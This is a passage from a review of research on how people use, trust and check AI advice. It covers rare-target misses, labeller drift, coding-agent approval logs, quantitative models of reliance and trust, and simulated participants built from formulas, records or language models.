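People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping photographs. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments with the same result for mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. The Association for Psychological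 Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

It is tempting to call this carelessness, but a perfectly rational searcher would also miss more rare targets. Suppose the evidence in a picture is a score that averages 0 without a target and 3 with one, and varies around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The searcher says yes when the score exceeds a threshold *c*. If a share *p* of pictures contain a target, and a miss costs *r* times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is

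*c* = 3/2 + (1/3) ln[(1 − *p*)/(*r·p*)].

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and half the pictures contain a target, *c* is 1.5 and the searcher misses 7 per cent of targets. If only one picture in a hundred contains a target, *c* rises to about 3.03 and the searcher misses 51 per cent. At that lower rate, missing 30 per cent would be right for someone who thought a miss about five times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a cancer or a gun in a suitcase is surely worse than that. As with rare checking, we can't call the behaviour a bias until we know how bad each error is and who bears the consequences.

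The model leaves out the search itself, and some misses have a simpler cause. People who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row start pressing the button too soon, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives this as the explanation in some circumstances. Letting people correct their last answer can help with those misses. The rest of the effect is harder to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, as expected if it lowered people's threshold for answering "yes".

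A person who checks an AI's output is also searching for something rare. As the AI improves, say from one error in ten cases to one in a hundred, each remaining error probably becomes harder to catch, though the 30 per cent figure for photographs can't be assumed to hold for legal summaries or code.

The rarity of events also complicates the cockpit experiments. Skitka's students without the computer aid had to notice every event themselves, while students with it had to notice only the few it failed to announce. The students with the aid missed more of those few events, which may be because of automation bias or because the events they had to notice were rarer. Separating the two explanations would take a third group with no aid and equally rare events.

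### Labellers who drift

A person's previous answer can also influence their next one. Some people tend to repeat their last answer, so a long run of the same label may be a sign that a labeller has stopped thinking about each case. Others avoid repeating it, as in the gambler's fallacy, where a loan officer who has approved four applications in a row feels that a rejection is due.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for runs of identical labels in the work of three students who judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students, measured with a version of kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels to choose from, this means two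 students agreed on about 94 per cent of tweets at first and 68 per cent at the end. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear trend for two of the three students.

Abdulmumin and colleagues read the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot. They may be right, but runs also grow when a labeller simply uses one label more. If each label is independent of the last and label *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the total, the average run is

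1/(1 − Σ*pᵢ*²).

For the mix of labels in the finished dataset, that comes to 1.62, in the middle of the observed range. A student who called 60 per cent of tweets neutral, 30 per cent negative and 10 per cent positive would average 1.85 even if they judged every tweet afresh. The change may have happened because the student moved the line between negative and neutral, which was by far the most common disagreement. A reminder to concentrate wouldn't fix that kind of drift.

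Speed was a poor warning sign. The students' time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest drop seems to reflect practice, because it came between the first two batches, while agreement was still high.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those spread over more than a day. But the students spread out their labelling most in the later batches, when they also had coursework and tests, so other changes may explain part of the gap. The software hid their labels from one another, but students working at the same time might have been in the same room and talking, which would raise agreement without improving the labels. High agreement also doesn't rule out drift, because all three students could have drifted in the same direction.

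Drift is easier to identify in tasks with correct answers, such as sorting pictures of everyday objects. Mou and colleagues analysed CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories such as cat, truck and ship. Eighteen workers were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on their second hundred images than on their first hundred, and nine of these had passed the dataset's attention checks. Other people remained accurate on the same images, so the images did not cause the drop.

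Nine workers in 2,571 is about one in 286. Chance alone would produce a few falls of this size. Among 2,571 workers who were always 95 per cent accurate, perhaps one or two would show such a fall, and less accurate workers would show them more often. So the result is good evidence that attention checks can miss large drift, and equally good evidence that such drift is rare in a short, easy task. Comparing two sets of a hundred can't reliably detect a loss of only 3 or 4 points.

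In the individual records, accuracy rose and fell irregularly instead of following a smooth fatigue curve. One of the nine workers improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Another dropped to about 15 per cent accuracy for some 20 images mid-session, then returned to normal. This worker still passed nine of the ten attention checks, which were spread over 200 images, so a lapse that short would include only one check on average.

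### Approving a coding agent's requests

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs. Many ask the user's permission before they change a file or run a command, so the developer's logs contain a long series of yes-or-no judgements by the same person, often over months. These logs seem ideal for studying how judgement changes over time. If new users approve 90 per cent of requests and experienced users approve 98, the difference might suggest that people stop checking.

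We can't establish that from the log, because an approval rate doesn't show whether the person refused the right cases. Agreement rates have the same weakness, but it is worse here because harmful requests are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect checker approves 98 per cent of all requests, only two percentage points less than a user who approves everything without reading it.

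Approval rates can rise over time for reasons other than users becoming less careful. The developer may have released a better agent. Users may have learned to give it clearer instructions, or to recognise safe commands at a glance. Those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it, leaving only the trusting ones among experienced users. Changes in settings can also affect the rate. Someone who tells the agent to stop asking about harmless commands will then see mostly risky requests, so their approval rate may fall even though they are no more careful than before.

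Users can still catch problems after approving a request. A programmer may approve everything an AI agent asks to do, then watch it work and stop it when something looks wrong, or review all the code at the end. To find out whether experienced users catch fewer harmful requests, a developer would have to know which requests were harmful, follow the same users over time, and count both the harmful requests they refused and the ones they caught later.

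## Models of how a person uses advice

You can't tell from a log of approvals how a user reached each decision, so researchers write down a rule for how a person gets from advice to a decision, then test it against what people do. This rule is the function *f* from the opening section. Engineers also use such rules to simulate users or to choose which advice to show, and a bad rule will mislead them either way.

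### How far an estimate moves

The simplest model is for numerical estimates. A person makes an estimate, sees advice and makes a second estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the gap that they close:

*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures what fraction of the way a person moves from their own estimate to the advice. If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 70 kilograms, sees an algorithm's estimate of 80, and settles on 73, their weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if they ignored the algorithm and 1 if they copied it. Logg, Minson and Moore used this measure in their study of algorithm appreciation.

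Whether 0.3 is too little depends on how accurate each estimate is. If the errors of both average out to zero and are unrelated, and their standard deviations are *σₕ* for the person and *σₐ* for the algorithm, the most accurate blend has

*w* = *σₕ*² / (*σₕ*² + *σₐ*²).

For a person whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms and an algorithm with 5, this comes to 0.8. But people and algorithms often make the same mistakes, because they look at the same photograph. If their errors have a correlation *ρ*, the best weight becomes

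*w* = (*σₕ*² − *ρσₕσₐ*) / (*σₕ*² + *σₐ*² − 2*ρσₕσₐ*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the same person should give the algorithm's advice a weight of exactly 1, which means copying it, because their own guess adds nothing.

The measure is unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice, and undefined when the two are equal. Averages can also mislead, because an average of 0.3 across ten people could mean that each moved 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, or that three copied it and seven ignored it. The same problem comes up below with beliefs about an AI's accuracy.

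### Anchoring as a distorted update

For yes-or-no questions, the benchmark is Bayes' rule. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. An ideal reasoner multiplies the prior odds of yes by the ratio for the case itself and the ratio for the AI's advice, and answers yes if the result is above 1. This calculation assumes that the evidence from the case and the AI's advice are independent given the true answer.

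Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model biases by raising each factor to a power:

odds of yes = (ratio for the case)^*α* × (ratio for the advice)^*β* × (prior odds)^*γ*.

An ideal reasoner has all three exponents equal to 1. In *confirmation bias*, *γ* is above 1 and the person holds too strongly to what they believed beforehand. In *anchoring*, *β* is above 1, and the person starts from the AI's answer and adjusts too little. The radiologist in an earlier example, who gave the AI half the weight it deserved, had a *β* of one half.

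Suppose an AI is right 70 per cent of the time whichever answer is true, so its "yes" favours yes by 7 to 3. The prior odds are even, and the person's own evidence favours "no" by 4 to 1. The correct odds of yes are then 7 to 12, so the person should overrule the AI. A *β* of 2 squares the AI's ratio to 49 to 9, which raises the odds of yes to 49 to 36, and the person follows the AI.

Rastogi and colleagues used participants' rate of agreement with the AI as a stand-in for *β*, which they did not estimate. A larger *β* means more agreement if nothing else changes. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. They practised on 15 cases, then judged 36 with the AI's prediction in view, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction of medium difficulty. People disagreed with 48 per cent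 of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had.

This fits the theory that people anchor because adjusting takes effort and they stop early. But extra seconds also let someone read more of the student's record, which would give them more evidence of their own without changing how they weigh the AI's advice. The rate of agreement can't be used to distinguish these two explanations.

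A second experiment, with 479 people, tried to use this result. Some participants got 25 seconds for cases where the AI was unsure and 10 seconds for cases where it was confident. Extra time did little by itself. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people given 25 seconds were right in 61.8 per cent of cases without its answer but only 37.5 per cent with it. Telling people that the AI's confidence was low raised the latter figure to 43.8 per cent. Over all cases, every group scored between 61 and 62 per cent, so seeing the AI's answers did not improve any group's overall accuracy.

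People who got extra time without an explanation also agreed less often with the AI's confident predictions, 84 per cent of the time compared with 88 per cent in the groups with constant or random time limits. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long pauses made the AI look worse than it was. A model with a fixed *β* cannot represent this effect, because it assumes the person is the same on the fortieth case as on the first.

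### Reliance that nobody observes

Calculating weight of advice requires an estimate the person made before seeing the advice. Many real systems show the advice and the case together, so nobody knows what the person would have answered alone. If the final answer matches the AI's, the person may have followed the advice or reached the same answer independently.

Tejeda, Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers (2022) built a cognitive model to separate these possibilities. They had 60 online workers sort noisy pictures into 16 categories such as bear, oven and bicycle, with blocks of 48 pictures with an AI's help alternating with blocks of 16 without it. The unaided blocks show how able each person is and how hard each picture is. The model turns these into *θ*, the chance that a given person would classify a given picture correctly alone:

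ln[*θ* / (1 − *θ*)] = *s·a* − *d*.

Here *a* is the person's ability, *d* is the picture's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the picture separates able people from less able ones. Examiners use the same kind of formula to score tests.

The model then assumes that a person who already agrees with the AI keeps their answer, and that a person who disagrees switches to the AI's answer with probability *r*. When the AI is right, the person's chance of ending up right is therefore

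*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*r*.

If a person would get 60 per cent of a set of pictures right alone, and gets 80 per cent right when the AI's advice is correct, *r* is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The person agrees with the AI on 80 per cent of the pictures, but would have given the same answer without it on three-quarters of those.

The model let the switching probability vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which of three AIs the person had. People switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall. To check these inferences, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 75 people answered before seeing the AI's advice, so every switch was visible. The observed switching followed the same pattern as the inferred switching, though the numbers did not match exactly. This is a stronger test than a good fit to the original data, because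 the researchers measured switching directly in a separate group.

The average strategies also scored in or near the top 10 per cent of all the strategies that the model allows. This is much better than most of the results in this report would suggest. But people in these experiments had advantages that a loan officer lacks. They were good at recognising the things pictured, such as bears and ovens, knew when a picture was too blurred to make out, and were told the correct answer every time.

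### Predicting acceptance from the case

Another approach is to predict directly whether a person will accept a recommendation, based on factors such as the AI's stated confidence and what is at stake. *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?* (Wang, Lu and Yin, 2022) compared a family of such models on people's assessments of loan risk. In each model, the person first works out how good each option is, then chooses with some randomness, favouring the better one.

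Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *L* points, and the AI's recommendation has a probability *c* of being right. The expected gain is (1 + *L*)*c* − *L* from accepting and 1 − (1 + *L*)*c* from rejecting. The difference is

(1 + *L*)(2*c* − 1).

With two possible answers, the AI's confidence *c* in the one it recommends is never below one half, so someone with no view of their own would never gain by rejecting it. The model must therefore include the person's own judgement to explain most rejections. Let *h* be the probability that the person gives to the AI's answer. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of combining *h* with *c*, including averaging them and *naive Bayes*, which multiplies the odds as though the two judgements were independent. If the AI is 70 per cent confident and the person is 60 per cent sure that it is wrong, *h* is 0.4. Averaging then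 gives the AI's answer a 55 per cent chance of being right, and naive Bayes gives it 61 per cent. If both are 60 per cent sure of the same answer, averaging leaves the figure at 60 per cent and naive Bayes raises it to 69 per cent.

Both rules favour accepting the AI's advice exactly when *c* + *h* is greater than 1, which means the AI is surer than the person who disagrees with it. They differ only in how sure the person ends up. Data on choices can therefore distinguish them only through the randomness in those choices, since people waver more often when they are less sure. The difference would matter more if the person could also ask for a second opinion, because someone who combines by naive Bayes would ask less often when they and the AI agree.

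The models that included the person's own judgement explained the choices better than those that used only the AI's confidence. Wang and colleagues also found that people distort probabilities, replacing *p* with

*p*^*k* / [*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*].

This raises the odds to the power *k*, so it is the same distortion as *β* in the anchoring model. When more was at stake, people acted as though the AI was less likely to be right and relied more on their own judgement. The formula for expected gain doesn't predict this, because raising *L* makes the better option more attractive but never changes which option is better.

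These models need an accurate estimate of *h*, but a system that shows its advice immediately has no direct record of *h*. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimates where a particular person is likely to be right by fitting a decision tree, a kind of flow chart, to decisions the person has already made on cases with known answers. The person then edits the tree's rules, because a few dozen decisions are not enough to infer how someone thinks. The model by Tejeda and colleagues needs trials in which people decide without advice, but people don't have to describe their reasoning.

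A developer who only wants to predict whether people will accept advice could train a general-purpose classifier on past behaviour, without modelling how they use the advice. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, point out that such a classifier adapts easily to any form of assistance but explains little about why people behave as they do. They model advice as changing how much weight a person gives to each piece of information about a case, and report that their model predicts behaviour more accurately than the alternatives they tested.

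### Trust that rises and falls

All the models so far leave out learning. Lee and Moray (1992) added it in a study of people running a simulated pasteurisation plant that sometimes developed faults. People rated their trust after each run, and the researchers fitted a regression of roughly this form:

*Tₜ* = *φTₜ₋₁* + *b₀Pₜ* + *b₁Pₜ₋₁* + *g₀Fₜ* + *g₁Fₜ₋₁* + error,

where *T* is trust, *P* is how well the plant performed and *F* is the size of any fault. The coefficient *φ* makes trust sluggish. If it were 0.6, about a fifth of a change in trust would remain three runs later. This model predicts a rating rather than a choice, so someone using it to predict reliance needs a second model that gets from the rating to the choice.

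Guo and Yang (2021) replaced the regression with a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate of success. In their model, a person behaves as if counting successes (*S*) and failures (*F*), and their expected trust is *S*/(*S* + *F*). A right answer increases *S* and a wrong one increases *F*, by amounts that can differ from person to person. In data from 39 people who worked with simulated drones, the model's typical prediction error was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

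Suppose someone starts with 2 successes and 2 failures, so trust is 0.50. The AI then gives eight right answers, which brings the counts to 10 and 2 and trust to 0.83. Next it makes an error, which this person counts three times, so the counts become 10 and 5 and trust falls to 0.67. If the error had counted only once, trust would have fallen to 0.77. The AI now needs 15 right answers in a row to bring trust back to 0.83.

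Experience doesn't correct this imbalance. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, trust settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75. This would produce something like the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. The model also handles changes in the AI poorly. As the counts grow, each new answer matters less, so the model predicts that a person who has seen thousands of cases would barely react if an update made the AI much worse. Some versions deal with this by giving older evidence less weight.

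A *hidden Markov model* represents trust as a few distinct states that nobody observes directly. The model in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) has three parts. The initial part gives the probability of starting in each trust state, based on the person's background and the first case. The transition part gives the probability of moving from one state to another, based on the new case and whether the person was right to accept or reject the last advice. The decision part gives the probability of accepting advice in each state.

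An example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. A person accepts 90 per cent of advice in a high-trust state and 40 per cent in a low-trust state, and the two states are equally likely at first. If the person accepts a piece of advice, the probability of high trust rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69 per cent. If they reject it, the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or 14 per cent, so a rejection is much more informative than an acceptance. Now suppose the person accepted, the advice turned out to be wrong, and such an error moves 30 per cent of high-trust people to low trust. The probability of high trust drops from 69 to 48 per cent, and the probability that the person accepts the next piece of advice is about 64 per cent.

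Li and colleagues fitted their model to data from 245 online workers who each judged whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. A version with three trust states fitted best. The model predicted acceptance of the AI's advice more accurately than the alternatives, which included logistic regression, a neural network with memory, and an adaptation of the cost-benefit model by Wang and colleagues. The logistic regression used only the current case and the last piece of feedback, so it was bound to be poor at capturing effects that build up over time. The neural network is a fairer comparison, but 4,900 decisions are not much data for training one.

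The fitted model suggests that the stakes affect reliance mainly by changing trust, while feedback affects reliance both directly and through trust. Trust states were more stable when the stakes were higher. Every participant's AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so these data can't show how trust would respond to a much more or less accurate one.

Calling the hidden variable "trust" is an interpretation. Li and colleagues treat it as an emotion, drawing on theories from psychology, but the fitting procedure only picks out whatever makes acceptances cluster in time. A person who got bored and started clicking "accept" would appear to be in a high-trust state, and so might a person who came to doubt their own ability. Participants also gave no answer before seeing the advice, so an acceptance could simply mean that they already agreed with it.

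Robotics researchers use similar models for a slightly different decision. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot chooses between attempting a task alone and asking its human supervisor for help. The robot tracks the supervisor's trust, which is either high or low and changes depending on how hard the task was, how it went and whether the robot asked for help.

### Reported beliefs that stay put

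The beta model predicts that a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy will move a little after every answer. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* by asking people for their estimates. 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with ten trials of each task. After every trial, they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future.

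People carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone's estimate was at the end of a task, they started the next one 3 or 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since someone who finds that an AI is good at grammar has learned at least a little about who built it. Within a task, people's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would under the beta model. These estimates were the main influence on whether people used the AI's answer.

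To say "half as far", the researchers had to know how strongly each person held their opening belief, so they asked people beforehand what they would believe after a single right or wrong answer. Suppose someone starts at 60 per cent and expects to go up to 64 after one right answer. If the opening belief is worth *n* earlier answers, then (0.6*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1) = 0.64, and *n* is 9. These forecasts made sense for 440 of the 720 person-and-task combinations, and for those the researchers compared people with their own expectations. For another 216, they assumed that the opening belief was worth ten answers.

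In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same team reanalysed the data in Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) and found that the average described very few of the individual reports. The estimate did not change after 67.3 per cent of trials. They measured updating as the slope of actual changes against the changes in the beta model, where 1 is a full update and 0 is none. The slope was 0.49 over all trials but 0.95 over the trials where the estimate moved. The lower overall slope came from combining reports that did not change with reports that moved about as far as they should, rather than from slow learning across the population.

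The data don't show that some people never revise their beliefs while the rest revise them almost perfectly. Selecting only the trials where the reported belief changed raises the slope. Suppose the evidence calls for a rise of 10 points each time, but a person's belief rises by only 5, and they report it to the nearest 10. Half their reports don't change and half rise by 10, so their slope is 0.5 overall and 1 among the reports that changed. This almost exactly matches the observed pattern, even though the person updates by the same small amount every time. Rounding to the nearest 10 can't explain everything, since about 9 per cent of the changes were smaller than 5 points. But Biswas and colleagues accept that an unchanged report may hide a small change of belief, and they don't claim to have found two kinds of people.

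They also fitted 18 models to each person's sequence of ten reports in a task. These included:

- a model in which the belief never changes;
- the beta model, with various distortions;
- a *threshold* model, in which a report stays put until the evidence has moved far enough from it, then catches up at once;
- a *good-news, bad-news* model, in which the belief closes one fixed share of the gap after a success and a different share after a failure.

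In the main comparison, which covered 656 sequences and 13 of the models, the no-change model fitted best for 35.5 per cent of sequences and the good-news, bad-news model for 26.1 per cent. The undistorted beta model fitted best for only six sequences. Ten reports are too few for these labels to be reliable. When the researchers generated artificial sequences from known models and reran the comparison, it identified the right model 60 per cent of the time for no-change, 48 per cent for the threshold model and only 4 per cent for some others. The scoring method also favours simple models, and no model is simpler than no-change.

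People were somewhat consistent across tasks, with 42 of the 240 having the no-change label in all three and 125 in none. This consistency could also come from a habit of using the slider coarsely, so it doesn't settle what the label means. The researchers found no clear link with AI literacy, self-confidence or general trust in automation. The best predictor of movement was how surprising the feedback was. But people who never moved had seen feedback just as surprising as everyone else's, and by the end of a task their estimates were an average of 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 for the others.

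### When the same choices need different remedies

When people follow too much wrong advice, a developer can't always tell why from their choices, because two different causes can affect those choices in exactly the same way.

In their anchoring experiments, Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, when its true accuracy was about 70 per cent on the data used to build it. Someone who believes the 85 per cent figure and reasons perfectly weights each prediction by a ratio of 85 to 15. Someone who knows the true accuracy but anchors, with a *β* of about 2, uses almost the same ratio, because (70/30)² is 5.4 and 85/15 is 5.7. The two will therefore make the same decisions in nearly every case. The first person needs to be told the true accuracy, but the second already knows it and might instead be helped by deciding before seeing the advice. Asking people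 how accurate they think the AI is would distinguish the two, and so would telling different groups different figures.

Slow learning raises the same difficulty. In the beta model, a person who gives each new answer half its proper weight is indistinguishable from one who gives it full weight but started with a belief twice as firm. If the person doubts the feedback, the developer could make it more credible or easier to take in. If the person has a firm belief because they have used similar systems for years, they may be right to change it slowly, and the developer's only honest option is to provide more evidence. The forecasts that Biswas and colleagues collected help distinguish these cases. Someone who expected their belief to rise from 60 to 64 per cent after a right answer, but only reached 62, is giving the answer about half the weight they said they would.

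In other cases the developer can find the answer in the person's choices, but only by looking at the right ones. The person in the earlier example would classify 60 per cent of some pictures correctly alone and switches to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements. Suppose a second person has the same ability but has stopped looking carefully because the AI is there. This person would get only 40 per cent right at that level of effort, and switches in two-thirds of disagreements. When the AI is right, each person is right 80 per cent of the time. When it is wrong, a person is right only if they saw the correct answer and kept it, which has a probability of *θ*(1 − *r*). This is 30 per cent for the first person and 13 per cent for the second.

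The model by Tejeda and colleagues estimates ability from unaided trials, so it assumes that people look just as carefully when they have help. If they look less carefully, some of the effect of their reduced effort will be counted as a greater willingness to switch to the AI's answer. A developer who relied on the model might then warn these people to trust the AI less, when they need a reason to look at the picture. To detect the error, the developer needs enough cases where the advice is known to be wrong, and an accurate AI produces very few.

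## Simulated people for testing a system

An accurate AI makes so few mistakes that a developer could wait months to learn how people handle them. Simulated people can face thousands of wrong recommendations in a minute, without risk to patients. The developer also knows how accurate each simulated person is at every moment, which nobody knows about a real person, and can test two versions of a system on the same simulated person.

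Systems that learn by trial and error need even more decisions. Zhang and colleagues used ten million training steps to teach a system to divide cases between an AI and an expert who tires. If each step were a mammogram that took 55 seconds to read, one radiologist reading nonstop would need 17 years.

Engineers build these people from formulas, from records of real people, or from language models.

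### People made from a formula

Zhang and colleagues describe a person by how accurate they are after handling *n* cases in a session of length *L*. Accuracy starts at *a₀* and rises to a peak of *a₁* during a warm-up, which takes up a share *p* of the session:

accuracy = *a₀* + (*a₁* − *a₀*)(*n* / *pL*)².

It then falls towards a floor of *a₂* along a logistic curve, which drops slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

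accuracy = *a₂* + (*a₁* − *a₂*) / (1 + exp[*k*(*n* − *mL*)]).

Here *k* sets how steep the fall is, and *m* is the point in the session at which it is half complete.

One of their example people starts at an accuracy of 0.8, peaks at 0.95 and has a floor of 0.5, with *k* = 0.09, *m* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.025. If this person handles all 100 cases in a session, the warm-up is over by the third case. At case 50 the exponential equals 1, so accuracy is 0.5 + 0.45/2, or 0.725. At case 80 it equals 14.9, so accuracy is 0.5 + 0.45/15.9, or about 0.53. By comparison, the English radiologists' odds of detecting a cancer fell by about 4 per cent over 100 women, and that fall may have been due to chance.

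The formula has two odd consequences. Only cases that the person handles count towards *n*, so they neither tire nor recover while the AI is working. And because the midpoint is a share of the session, the same person would still be 94.5 per cent accurate at case 50 of a 200-case session, as though they knew in advance how long the session would be.

The engineer also has to decide which wrong answer a simulated person gives. Zhang and colleagues spread the errors evenly, so with *K* possible labels, a simulated person with accuracy *a* gives each wrong label with probability (1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1). One of their datasets has four categories of colon tissue, including normal tissue, adenoma (a benign growth) and adenocarcinoma (a cancer). At case 50, the simulated pathologist gives each of the three wrong answers 9.2 per cent of the time, and so is as likely to mistake normal tissue for cancer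 as to mistake a benign growth for cancer. A real pathologist would not make these two mistakes equally often.

These errors are pure noise, because even at the lowest accuracy the right answer is three times as likely as any one wrong answer. Testing a system only on such simulated people therefore leaves out biased raters.

### People replayed from records

Mou and colleagues started from records of real people instead. Their system had to learn from a person's answer to every training image. The CIFAR-10H workers had labelled only the 10,000 test images, so the researchers had to simulate answers for the 50,000 training images. They chose three of the eighteen workers whose accuracy had dropped sharply and smoothed each one's record into a curve with 50 steps. At each step, the simulated worker is right with the probability given by the curve, whatever the image shows.

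A curve like this can include a sudden lapse and recovery, which the fatigue formula can't produce. But it leaves out the difficulty of the case, which matters for deferral because the cases an AI hands over are usually the hard ones.

Suppose an AI classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and all 100 of its errors are among the 200 images with its lowest confidence scores. It passes those 200 to a person who is 95 per cent accurate overall. If the person's errors fall at random, they get 190 of the 200 right, for a total of 990. But if the person finds the same images hard, all 50 errors they would make on the full 1,000 could be among those 200. They would then get 150 right, for a total of 950, which is no better than the person working alone.

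To check whether this had misled them, Mou and colleagues replayed the three workers' actual answers in their original order. The table shows the accuracy of the same trained system, a recurrent network that tracks the worker over time.

| Worker | Simulated answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 93.7% | 91.5% |
| 1004 | 93.7% | 90.8% |
| 54 | 94.8% | 96.1% |

With 200 real answers from each worker, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The system's advantage over one that ignored time was also about the same in both tests, so ignoring the difficulty of each image seems to have done little harm here. It might do more harm with X-rays, which are much harder to classify than pictures of cats and trucks.

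The replay used the same sessions that had supplied the curves. Worker 1004 lapsed between about the 100th and 120th images, but there is no reason to expect a lapse at the same point the next day. A system trained on the curve can learn when the lapses occur in that session. This seems to be mostly what happened, since accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points when the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the workers were right.

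### Language models as participants

A language model can read the instructions for an experiment and answer as a participant would, so a developer doesn't need a new formula for every task. Binz and colleagues (2025) built one such model, Centaur, by further training Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised models of the individual tasks.

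Some critics object to calling this a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025) describes it in *Not Even Wrong* as a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that two systems can give the same answers by different processes. This may not matter to a developer who only wants realistic behaviour. The program AlphaFold, for example, is useful for predicting the shapes of proteins even though it doesn't model how they fold, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

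Namazova and colleagues found a problem with using Centaur to simulate participants in tests. Centaur predicts a real participant's next choice from that person's earlier choices, but when it simulates a participant, it has only its own earlier choices as input. A model can therefore predict choices accurately and still simulate them badly. For example, someone might play one slot machine for 50 rounds, then another for 50 rounds because the first has stopped paying. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of their last 99 choices, but a simulated player that follows this rule never switches machines.

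Centaur had much the same problem. In some runs of a task like this one, it never adapted after the payouts reversed, although it had predicted choices better than the original Llama. A formula generated the choices in that task, but the other two tasks used human data. In one, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur running alone did not reproduce this, even though it was trained on that task. In the other, a card-sorting task outside its training, it made far more errors than people do.

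Anyone testing a new form of advice needs a model that can run without data on people's earlier choices, because nobody has used the new system yet. The trust model by Li, Lu and Yin predicts people's next choices well, but that is not enough to show that it can run this way.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models' reliance on an AI with that of 50 people in an earlier study, Rel-A.I. Those people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer and chose either to use the AI's full answer or to look up the answer themselves. The beginning was confident ("I'm certain it's"), moderate ("I think it's") or unsure ("I'm not sure it's"). The table shows how often people and three of the models chose to rely on the AI, averaged over questions in five subjects.

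| Wording | People | Phi 3.5 mini | Qwen 72B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 87% | 93% | 35% | 43% |
| Moderate | 54% | 93% | 22% | 33% |
| Unsure | 9% | 77% | 0% | 11% |

Mistral Small at least gets the order right, but confident wording affects it less than half as much as it affects people. Across the 15 combinations of subject and wording, its rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 points. Guessing the overall human average for every combination would give an average error of 27.2 points. If each decision were independent, two samples of 50 people would differ by about 2.5 points.

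The models did even worse on differences between subjects. People relied on the AI 7 to 9 points more often for college mathematics than for law, but the gap for Qwen 72B with confident wording was 53 points. None of the models predicted these differences better than assuming there were none. Swapping the order of the two options, which should not matter, typically moved a model's rate by 4 to 8 points. Giving Phi 3.5 mini a variety of personalities brought its overall rates closer to the human ones but made its differences between subjects less accurate.

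Wang and Hu used only open models released in 2024, so current models may do better. Their test also concerns reliance in general rather than over-reliance. Participants chose before they saw an answer, so the results can't show whether a language model would accept the same wrong advice as people do.

A model's stated attitudes don't reliably show how it will choose, so its choices have to be tested directly. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compared eight models' ratings of how far they trusted algorithms and experts with the choices they made in simulated decisions, and the ratings did not consistently match the choices. The main results were about a year and a half old when the paper came out. This is a general problem for simulating people with models, because a developer who switches to a newer model has to validate it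 again.

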